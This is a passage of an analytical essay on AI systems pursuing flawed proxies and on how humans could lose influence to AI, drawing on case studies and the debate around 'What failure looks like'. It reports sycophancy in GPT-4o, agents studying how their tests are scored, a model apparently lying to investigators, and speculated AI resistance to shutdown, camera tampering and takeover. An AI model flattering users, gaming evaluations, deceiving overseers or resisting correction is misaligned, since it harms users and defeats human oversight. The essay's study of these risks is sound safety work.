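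The manufacturer began the repair by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change only what the algorithm predicted, to a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Getting the repair into use was harder. In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that the research had confirmed how well its model predicted cost, "which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). More than four years later, Obermeyer told the US Senate in written evidence that many of the biased algorithms he had studied were still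 in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He was referring to this family of products as a whole. He told senators it was unclear whether anyone still marketed the specific algorithm in the study, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

As UnitedHealth's reply suggests, the fault may have lasted because hospitals buy these products partly to control spending, and an algorithm that predicts spending gives them much of what they pay for. Obermeyer proposed that developers be barred from selling a cost predictor as a predictor of health needs, and that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms that pass an independent check. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes algorithms like this one, which are aimed at the wrong target, as "far more common" than algorithms that are aimed at the right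 target but work badly for some groups.

Illness is also a proxy, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones the programme can help most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and found that choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk led to meaningfully fewer emergency visits and hospital stays. The study didn't randomise patients, so other differences between the groups could explain some of this result. Still, it suggests that targeting illness instead of cost would recover only part of the value lost by targeting cost.

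### Engagement and what users want

Social media companies use an even looser proxy. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do any of ten things, such as retweet, reply, or linger for at least two minutes. In its own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when the newest tweets came first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of whether 806 American users preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm showed them. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it. The table shows the difference that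 the algorithm made, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

A rise of 0.06 is about enough to move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, so the prediction achieved very little by the users' own account. For political tweets, it did worse than no ranking. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one isn't much like scrolling, but the study seems unlikely to have missed a large benefit for these reasons.

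Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, taking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of about twenty. The result was less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who think citizens should hear from their opponents would find that this measure leaves something out as well. (A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil opponents among them.)

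Individual preferences can also be a poor guide when people use something mainly because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. Students wanted $59 on average, but they were willing to pay $28 to leave if everyone else at their university left too. A company could therefore report high engagement from people who would rather its product didn't exist, and it couldn't detect this from clicks or an ordinary satisfaction survey.

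### Russell's claim about extreme users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a much stronger accusation in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change people as well as learning what they like. People with extreme views are more predictable, he said, which makes it easier to supply them with things they will click on. If he is right, recommenders already do on a small scale what Christiano expects of later systems, which is to raise the measure by altering the people they were supposed to serve.

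The mechanism requires an algorithm that gains from a user's future behaviour. An algorithm that only predicts whether somebody will reply to the next tweet would not benefit from persuading them slowly, and neither would Clarke's police service, which had to minimise complaints by the end of each day. But algorithms can be trained for longer-term results. Google researchers reported in 2019 that they had used reinforcement learning to recommend videos on YouTube, and Carroll, Russell and colleagues showed in 2022 that such training can lead a recommender to shift the preferences of simulated users. Nobody has shown that a deployed system made real users more extreme in order to predict them better.

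The largest experiments found no sign that feed algorithms make users more extreme, whether by Russell's mechanism or another. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some of more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. On Facebook they saw less abusive content but more from untrustworthy sources, so the engagement algorithm was better in at least that respect. In a companion study, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

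Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta, which owns both platforms, had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the experiment compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that limited misinformation more strictly than usual. This objection weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources more than the one about attitudes.

Critics have accused YouTube's recommendations of leading ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos. Milli and colleagues cite later research in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they already wanted such content. Liu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site and gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions in the short term.

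Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to increase or reduce the partisan hostility that about 1,250 people saw during the 2024 election campaign. Ten days of either change moved their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as Americans' feelings had ordinarily changed in three years. This shows that the content people see affects these feelings, but the experiment didn't compare X's algorithm with no algorithm.

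Gauthier and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with nearly 5,000 users over seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some current issues but didn't become more hostile to the other party. Those who switched the algorithm off didn't move back, probably because it had introduced them to conservative activists, whom they followed and then kept seeing in the newest-first feed.

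On this evidence, ranking algorithms can shift what people read and some of what they think, but Russell's claim that they make users more extreme remains unproven. The experiments can't rule it out, because they lasted only weeks or months, while people have used these feeds for more than a decade. They also changed the feeds of only a few users while the rest of the network stayed the same. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm spreads them, everyone sees those posts, including people whose feeds show the newest posts first.

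### When platforms change the objective

Companies sometimes notice that a proxy is failing and replace it. YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, reasoning that people don't keep watching a video that has tricked them. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20% and that the company accepted this because it expected viewers to get more value.

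Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people can spend hours on something and regret it. YouTube later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the rating was four or five. Few people answer such surveys, so it trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. That model serves the same purpose as the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and presumably has some of the same weaknesses. In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It reported a 70% drop in the amount Americans watched such videos through recommendations, counting only videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

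This is much like the early part of Christiano's story, in which people improve their proxies and add rules as problems appear. It seems to have helped, but most of the evidence comes from YouTube itself, and outside research is less encouraging. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations, and even "don't recommend channel" prevented less than half.

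A new objective can also be worse than the old one. From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post in 2021, employees suspected early on that this would favour provocative posts, and Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

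### A chatbot that agreed too much

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened, though only from the company's side.

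OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also included other changes, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

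Before release, the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better measure, but users may stay satisfied for a long time after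 the model persuades them of something false.

OpenAI removed an extreme case of sycophancy, but milder forms remained common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model came away more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who used a more critical model. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trains on such ratings, or competes for users, has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

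Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case, but that is still a large number for a product with millions of users. Users rated these conversations higher than usual. Ratings fell when users seemed to have acted on advice that didn't reflect their own values, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. Ratings can therefore reflect regret in some cases, but only if the user realizes that something has gone wrong.

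### How quickly people noticed

The time it took to find and fix these problems ranges from days to years.

| System and proxy | Time to notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: user ratings | About two days after full release | Complete within about two more days |
| Facebook: angry reactions | Early suspicions, confirmed after about two years | Complete after about three years |
| YouTube: clicks | Unclear | Replaced in 2012 and revised several times since |
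| Health algorithm: cost | At least four years | 84% in a test, but similar products remained in use in 2024 |

How quickly each fault was corrected depended mostly on who could see it. Anyone who asked GPT-4o about a bad idea could see that its praise was absurd, and OpenAI could go back to the old version. Patients whom the health algorithm passed over had no way of knowing it, and neither did their doctors. The fault appeared only when somebody compared thousands of records.

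The same thing can happen with a failure unrelated to race or cost. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had worked with the model every day, but they saw one alert at a time and couldn't judge its performance across all patients.

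Known failures are only the ones somebody noticed, so the quick repairs don't show that people will catch the failures that matter. Suppose ten flawed systems come into use each year, and people discover half of the flaws within a month and the other half only after twenty years. After a decade, 100 flawed systems would have come into use, and people would know about roughly 50 of them, all caught within a month. Someone who studied those cases would conclude that a flaw typically lasts no more than a month, although the true average is about ten years.

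People can't always undo a fault once they notice it. The X users who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. In April 2025, OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within days because few people wanted to keep the new one. But many people became attached even to the restored version. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. If a proxy had shaped what people wanted for several years, users might have resisted the repair.

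None of these systems hid anything from investigators. Recommenders and cost predictors can't detect that anyone is checking them, but AI agents can work out how a test scores them and act on it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, according to METR's investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators didn't notice the model lying about its findings but weren't confident that they would have.

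## Whether partial human influence would last

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because people at the company still decided which model ran on its computers. In Clarke's 1% world, people would have to keep that kind of control over a small part of the cosmos indefinitely, while AI systems pursuing proxies ran the rest.

Small risks add up over such a long time. If people have a 1% chance of losing their share in each century, they have a 37% chance of keeping it for 10,000 years and practically no chance of keeping it for a million. Settling the galaxies within reach would take billions of years, so people would need to make their share far more secure than any state or institution has ever been.

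### Five obstacles to taking control back

Clarke describes five things that could stop people from taking back control once proxies began to do serious harm: competition, lobbying, honest disagreement, dependence on the AI systems, and resistance by the systems themselves.

Competition can prevent a change that everybody wants. Suppose each of 100 companies can gain $1 million by using an AI system that does $10 million of damage, spread evenly across all of them. A company that adopts the system gains $1 million and bears only $100,000 of the damage it causes, so it goes ahead. Once all 100 have adopted it, each has gained $1 million and lost $10 million. But a company that gives up its system while the others keep theirs ends up $900,000 worse off.

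Clarke's example is software that predicts where crime will happen and is biased against people of colour. If a police chief stopped using it, reported crime might rise and the chief might miss the next promotion. Rohin Shah wondered whether people would reject such software even if they could decide for everyone, since the alternative might be more crime, higher costs and biased officers. Clarke accepted this, but added that using the software now could make it harder to get rid of later, when more capable systems could do more harm.

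Lobbying makes agreement even harder, because the people who profit from a proxy will pay to protect it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to limit its use of personal data. People can also disagree honestly about whether anything is wrong. Anyone who thinks society is doing well can point to the numbers that the AI systems have raised, while a critic may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Misinformation could add to the confusion even if it convinced no one, by distracting people trying to understand the problem.

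To explain dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. AI could be even harder to give up, because society would probably close most of its medical and law schools once AI systems did the work of doctors and lawyers.

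The AI systems might also resist being switched off. A general enough system could protect itself by distracting the public with other issues, cutting funds for research into better AI, or undermining opposition leaders. Clarke thinks that the other four obstacles might only delay a repair, but that resistance could prevent it for good. Shah also expected dependence and resistance to matter most.

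### Farming, climate change and New Zealand

Clarke looked for these obstacles in history. Early farmers seem to have had more epidemics and harder physical work than hunter-gatherers, and perhaps a worse diet, although researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming supported more people, so farming communities could displace their neighbours. After some generations, the farmers had too many people to live by hunting and had probably forgotten many of the skills it required.

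Farming is a good example of competition and dependence keeping people in a worse way of life for thousands of years, but it did not permanently lower human welfare. Farmers' descendants built societies in which many people live longer and more comfortably than any forager did. They could do this because humans still made the decisions and kept most of the benefits of later inventions. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems increasingly make the decisions and keep most of the benefits of new inventions.

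Competition, lobbying and disagreement have all affected the response to climate change. An electricity company that stops burning fossil fuels can lose business to one that continues. According to Clarke, five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. Scientists didn't reach a consensus about the cause of warming until the 1990s. However, the damage becomes irreversible for physical reasons, while governments still control their energy policies and can cut emissions whenever they can agree to.

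Clarke also suggested looking for cases in which people overcame such obstacles. Manufacturers of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for example, at first opposed regulation, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is now recovering. Countries have also destroyed all their declared stocks of chemical weapons, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than could build them. Inspectors can look for a weapons factory, and satellites can measure ozone, but it would be much harder to write a treaty against proxies that no longer matched what people wanted, especially if all the official measures were improving.

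Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori were the only people there when British explorers arrived in 1769. Tribes wanted guns because their rivals were buying them, and those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade with the British made Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, or roughly three cents a hectare. The British later broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land, and fought wars to keep control.

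Shah thought this fitted Christiano's scenario surprisingly well. Each chief had good reasons to trade, and people became richer while their influence over the country's future shrank. But the British already had a government, an army and aims of their own when they arrived, and they brought new diseases. In Part I, people build the AI systems themselves and can at first retrain them or switch them off.

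What happened afterwards also matters for Clarke's question, because Māori lost most of their land but not all of their influence. They have had their own seats in Parliament since the 1860s, and since 1985 a tribunal has been able to investigate breaches of the treaty as far back as 1840. In 1998 the government apologised to Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that had sold the land in 1848, and paid NZ$170 million, a small part of what the land was worth. A group can therefore hold a minor share of influence for 150 years and even win some back. Māori could do this because they could vote, protest and go to court in a country they shared with people who had come to see the seizures as unjust, whereas a system that minimises complaints has no reason to come to see its own actions that way.

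### Whether a bad proxy can lock in by itself

One critic of Clarke's list argued that none of his obstacles would make bad proxies permanent unless the AI systems sought power. Competition and disagreement make problems hard to solve today, but the critic saw no reason for them to get much worse over several centuries. Depending on AI isn't a lasting problem if people can still find and fix its faults, as YouTube did when it changed the goal of its recommendation system. Lobbying would matter if the owners of AI permanently had bad values, but that differs from the worry that AI won't do what its owners want. The remaining obstacle, resistance by the AI systems, is a form of power-seeking.

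Christiano largely agreed. He later wrote that he saw the catastrophic versions of his scenario as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem would become permanent. Without power-seeking, systems that are good only at measurable goals might fail to help people with slow and difficult tasks such as improving government. He classed that as a missed opportunity, similar to the failures of education systems, rather than an existential risk in itself.

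This narrows the scenario considerably, but a system can gain power without planning to seize it. Suppose that some trading systems mislead regulators by accident, make more money as a result, and attract more investment. After several rounds of investment, systems that mislead regulators will control most of the money, even if none of them was designed to mislead anyone. Competition between companies can select for behaviour like this without anyone intending it.

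A delay can also have permanent effects. If AI systems decided who owned distant galaxies while people spent fifty years undecided, people might never get a second chance to divide them. And the obstacles might last indefinitely if people became as attached to the systems as many users were to GPT-4o.

Other critics doubted that the problem would get that far. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the pseudonymous writer grue_slinky gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented an efficient way of solving a large class of optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used a computer to find himself the best diet and promised to eat whatever it recommended. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself. According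 to grue_slinky, people usually treat a new method this way. They try it on everything, discover where it fails, and stop using it there, mostly without doing much harm.

At the end of the 2010s, grue_slinky also saw no sign that Christiano's scenario was beginning, and asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as needing so much data. Flattering chatbots and agents that cheat on tests have since provided some evidence for the scenario. Those other weaknesses may well matter too, but a system that pursues a proxy can look successful, whereas a lack of data usually causes visible failures.

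The story about Dantzig has the same difficulty. He could see that nobody should drink 500 gallons of vinegar, and the computer could only make suggestions. Christiano is concerned with systems that already run most of the economy, and with the faults that remain in them after people have removed everything as obvious as the vinegar.

### Why a small share might not stay small

People could keep steering a few per cent of resources only if something stopped that share from growing or shrinking. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman expected the share to change, because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to fix the remaining problems or lose nearly everything. But he could imagine an exception in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remained under human control. If Japan and other countries then solved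 alignment, human-run and AI-run states could coexist from then on.

Japan produces a little under 4% of the world's output, so this patchwork could look much like Clarke's 1% world. However, its human-run states would have to keep up. If g is the gap between the growth rates of the two kinds of state, the human-steered share h changes over time according to

$$\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\,e^{-gt},$$

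where h₀ is the share at the start. Suppose people begin with half of all resources. If the AI-run states grow 5 percentage points faster each year, the human-steered share falls to 1% in about 92 years. If the gap is 50 points, which may be possible when machines can build more machines, it takes about 9 years. The decline stops only when growth rates become equal or the two sides agree on borders and respect them.

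Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he still expected them to prevent the most blatant disasters for a while, including AI systems tampering with the cameras that monitor them. A system learning to tamper with cameras would probably leave hints, which a weaker AI could spot and penalise. People could also build AI systems to defend against other AI systems. Christiano expected these protections to last a long time, measured by how much happens. AI could make a great deal happen in a single year, so this is consistent with his guess that a takeover might follow within about a year.

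Shulman hoped that partly aligned AI would fix the remaining problems. Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that such systems might pursue the wrong goal when people asked them to solve alignment. The plan would work if people could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced failures that people could already measure, so their success doesn't settle this disagreement.

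Donald Hobson thought that humans would eventually end up with nothing, though he allowed that they might live through decades of milder trouble first. An AI police system with the goal of getting people to obey the law could support education, remove lead pollution, or rewire everyone's brain, and he saw no clear line at which it would stop. He thought people would have no way to threaten such systems, and that the materials in their bodies and cities would be worth more to the systems than anything people could offer in trade. If the systems fought one another, people could die in the crossfire.

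His argument is strongest for systems that aim to maximise something without limit and place no value on humans. Leaving people one galaxy would mean giving up only one 20-billionth of everything within reach, but such systems would still take it if doing so used up less than that. Even a slight preference for leaving humans alone would be enough for them to leave it. Clarke thought such a preference somewhat more likely in systems pursuing proxies than in those pursuing arbitrary goals, because a proxy for human satisfaction at least has something to do with humans.

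People might also keep a little influence because nobody bothers to take it. Wei Dai suggested that AI systems which expected to gain most of the universe might see no reason to "rock the boat" by dispossessing humans. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a general collapse and would therefore try to prevent one. Dai replied that in early twentieth-century China, many army commanders became warlords at about the same time without any strong agreement between them. Peace that depends on a balance of power can last a long time and then end quickly once several parties see an advantage in breaking it.

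If AI strengthens human reasoning, as Shah hopes, people would instead fix their proxies early and keep nearly all of their influence. None of these writers presents a small, permanent human share as the most likely result. Their comments are informal and mostly from 2019 and 2020, but their reasons hold up fairly well, because whoever gains an advantage in technology or military power can usually use it to gain more.

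### When society stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the need for human work and cooperation has a large effect of its own, which is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

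People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, that income goes to whoever owns the AI, or in some cases to AI systems that effectively own themselves. Businesses then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

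Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. Long before the collapse, students may stop learning skills that they expect AI to have soon, and employers may stop paying to train people in them.

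Culture depends on people to spread its ideas, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced, chose and passed on most of what people read and watched. Kulveit and colleagues see a small sign of this in "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make some other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

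States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the army too much, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less to fear from its citizens and less reason to educate them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over the direction of the economy and the state. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways to make and share their art than they used to but little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Clarke's 1% world is an example of relative disempowerment, and it would last only if the disempowerment didn't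 become absolute.

A healthy state may not be enough to protect people from an economy that no longer needs them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens are no longer poor, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem has become a political one. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the institutions that might have restrained them.

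This adds a possible answer to the critic who thought only power-seeking AI could lock in a bad outcome. Companies and states already compete for money and power, and obedient AI would let them do so with less help from people. The police department in Christiano's example could then neglect its residents even if its AI systems fully understood what safety meant, because the city would no longer need the residents' taxes or votes.

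### Would obedient AI solve the problem?

Critics of the paper replied that people with obedient AI could ask it for advice. If an AI adviser warned that a new law would eventually leave citizens powerless, citizens could oppose the law while they could still vote. They could also own shares in AI companies and live on the profits. Kulveit answered that companies and governments, not individuals, build and use most AI, and that these organisations serve people less well than they appear to. An adviser that works for a company will help pursue the company's interests.

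*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether giving decisions to AI would be bad. Human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a serious objection to treating human influence as valuable in itself. A person who lets a good doctor choose a treatment gives up some control and is better off. But patients can change doctors, and the argument works only while people can dismiss an AI system that turns out to be wrong. The argument also assumes that the AI is aligned, which isn't true in Christiano's Part I.

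The same essay suggests that people could deal with problems as they arise, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives reasons to expect that they would try. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that stories of gradual decline include many ways for harm to reinforce itself and hardly any for society to push back, although new technologies have often provoked protest, regulation and political conflict. How people respond will also depend on what they believe AI is doing to them. Fear of losing control could start a political upheaval long before anyone has lost it, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

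Jedlička is right that smooth decline is unlikely, but opposition doesn't always restore human control. Christiano's scenario includes populist movements that attack the wrong targets. Conflict could also lead a frightened government to automate its police and army sooner. Jedlička argues that social conflict makes more futures possible, some of them worse, and doesn't treat it as a guarantee that people will succeed.

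Oil-rich countries offer one way to check the argument about states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of governments that earn money from oil instead of their citizens' work, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country whose government pays for its citizens' health care and education. It is a better example of a country where people are comfortable but have little power, since they can't vote the government out. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, and it has used the money for public benefit, though it still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

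The comparison supports the paper's main recommendation, which is to tax the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a tax on AI could itself make a government independent of its people. Paying some of the money directly to citizens might help. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which has made the fund very popular. Even so, the governor cut the dividend by about half when the state was short of money in 2016, although the state still needed its voters.

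### What happens to human skills

People can depend on AI without losing control of it, just as a hospital can depend completely on electricity without being run by the power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Skills matter because people who can't do a job may be unable to take it back from AI, or even to tell whether AI is doing it well.

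Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, provide some of the first measurements from ordinary medical work. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

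The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to having help. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the centres did far more examinations in the second period (1,382 in all, compared with 795), so tiredness or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

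*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a similar effect from a randomised experiment in which Turkish high-school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse on a later exam without AI than pupils who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and they did about as well on the exam as pupils who had never had AI. People can therefore use AI without losing skills if it is designed for that purpose, though a company that wants answers quickly has little reason to wait for its employees to learn.

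Society can also rebuild a lost skill if somebody still knows how to teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Clarke's worry about closed medical schools applies later, once the last human experts have died. The studies of doctors and pupils show that skills can weaken within months, but they provide little evidence of how a society would cope after several decades without human doctors.

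People could lose influence well before they lose their skills. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues suggest that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in the successful teams let AI make their value judgements, the work could move away from what people want even if a human still approved every decision.

### What a lasting share would need

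People would have the best chance of keeping a share if they had AI systems that were really trying to help them and were strong enough to defend it. The human-run states in Shulman's patchwork would be in this position. Part I assumes that people have failed to build such systems. They could then keep their share only if the AI systems around them didn't try to take it or stopped one another from taking it, and people would have no control over whether that continued.

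People's share could also last if its size no longer depended on competition. If they settled who owned what while they still had bargaining power, slower growth wouldn't shrink their share year after year. Any such agreement would need a way to punish those who broke it, because the stronger party may break its promises, as the British did after signing a treaty with the Māori.

For human influence to last, governments would have to keep depending on their citizens in the part of society that humans still steered. That could mean giving people direct ownership of AI companies, so that their income didn't depend on a politician's goodwill, and keeping human consent necessary for the use of force. Hospitals, courts and power companies could do a fixed part of their work without AI to preserve human skills and check the AI's work. These measures would cost money, so the law would have to apply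 them to every competitor, and countries would need to trust one another enough to pass similar laws.

The timing may be harder to get right than any of these measures. People can demand ownership, treaties and reserved jobs most effectively while companies and governments still need their work, but people may not see a reason to do so until their wages start to fall. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the process might take just a few years.

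## What experts have estimated

Most published estimates about advanced AI concern how likely a disaster is, and very few concern how much value would be lost. MacAskill has attempted an estimate of lost value for the future as a whole. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised his estimate to close to 10%, and by August 2025 it was 5% to 10%, according to Forethought.

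### An average over every surviving future

The first figure fits the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the attainable value. MacAskill raised the figure because a narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, people might reach a mostly-great future if most of them looked for it, or if some did and made moral trades with everyone else.

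He and Moorhouse doubt that most people would end up looking for the same thing. People today largely agree about health and wealth, but these help with almost any aim, and the agreement could end once everybody has plenty of both. They compare moral reflection to people walking away from a shared starting point, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moral progress has also depended on mistreated people speaking up for themselves, but chickens can't do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

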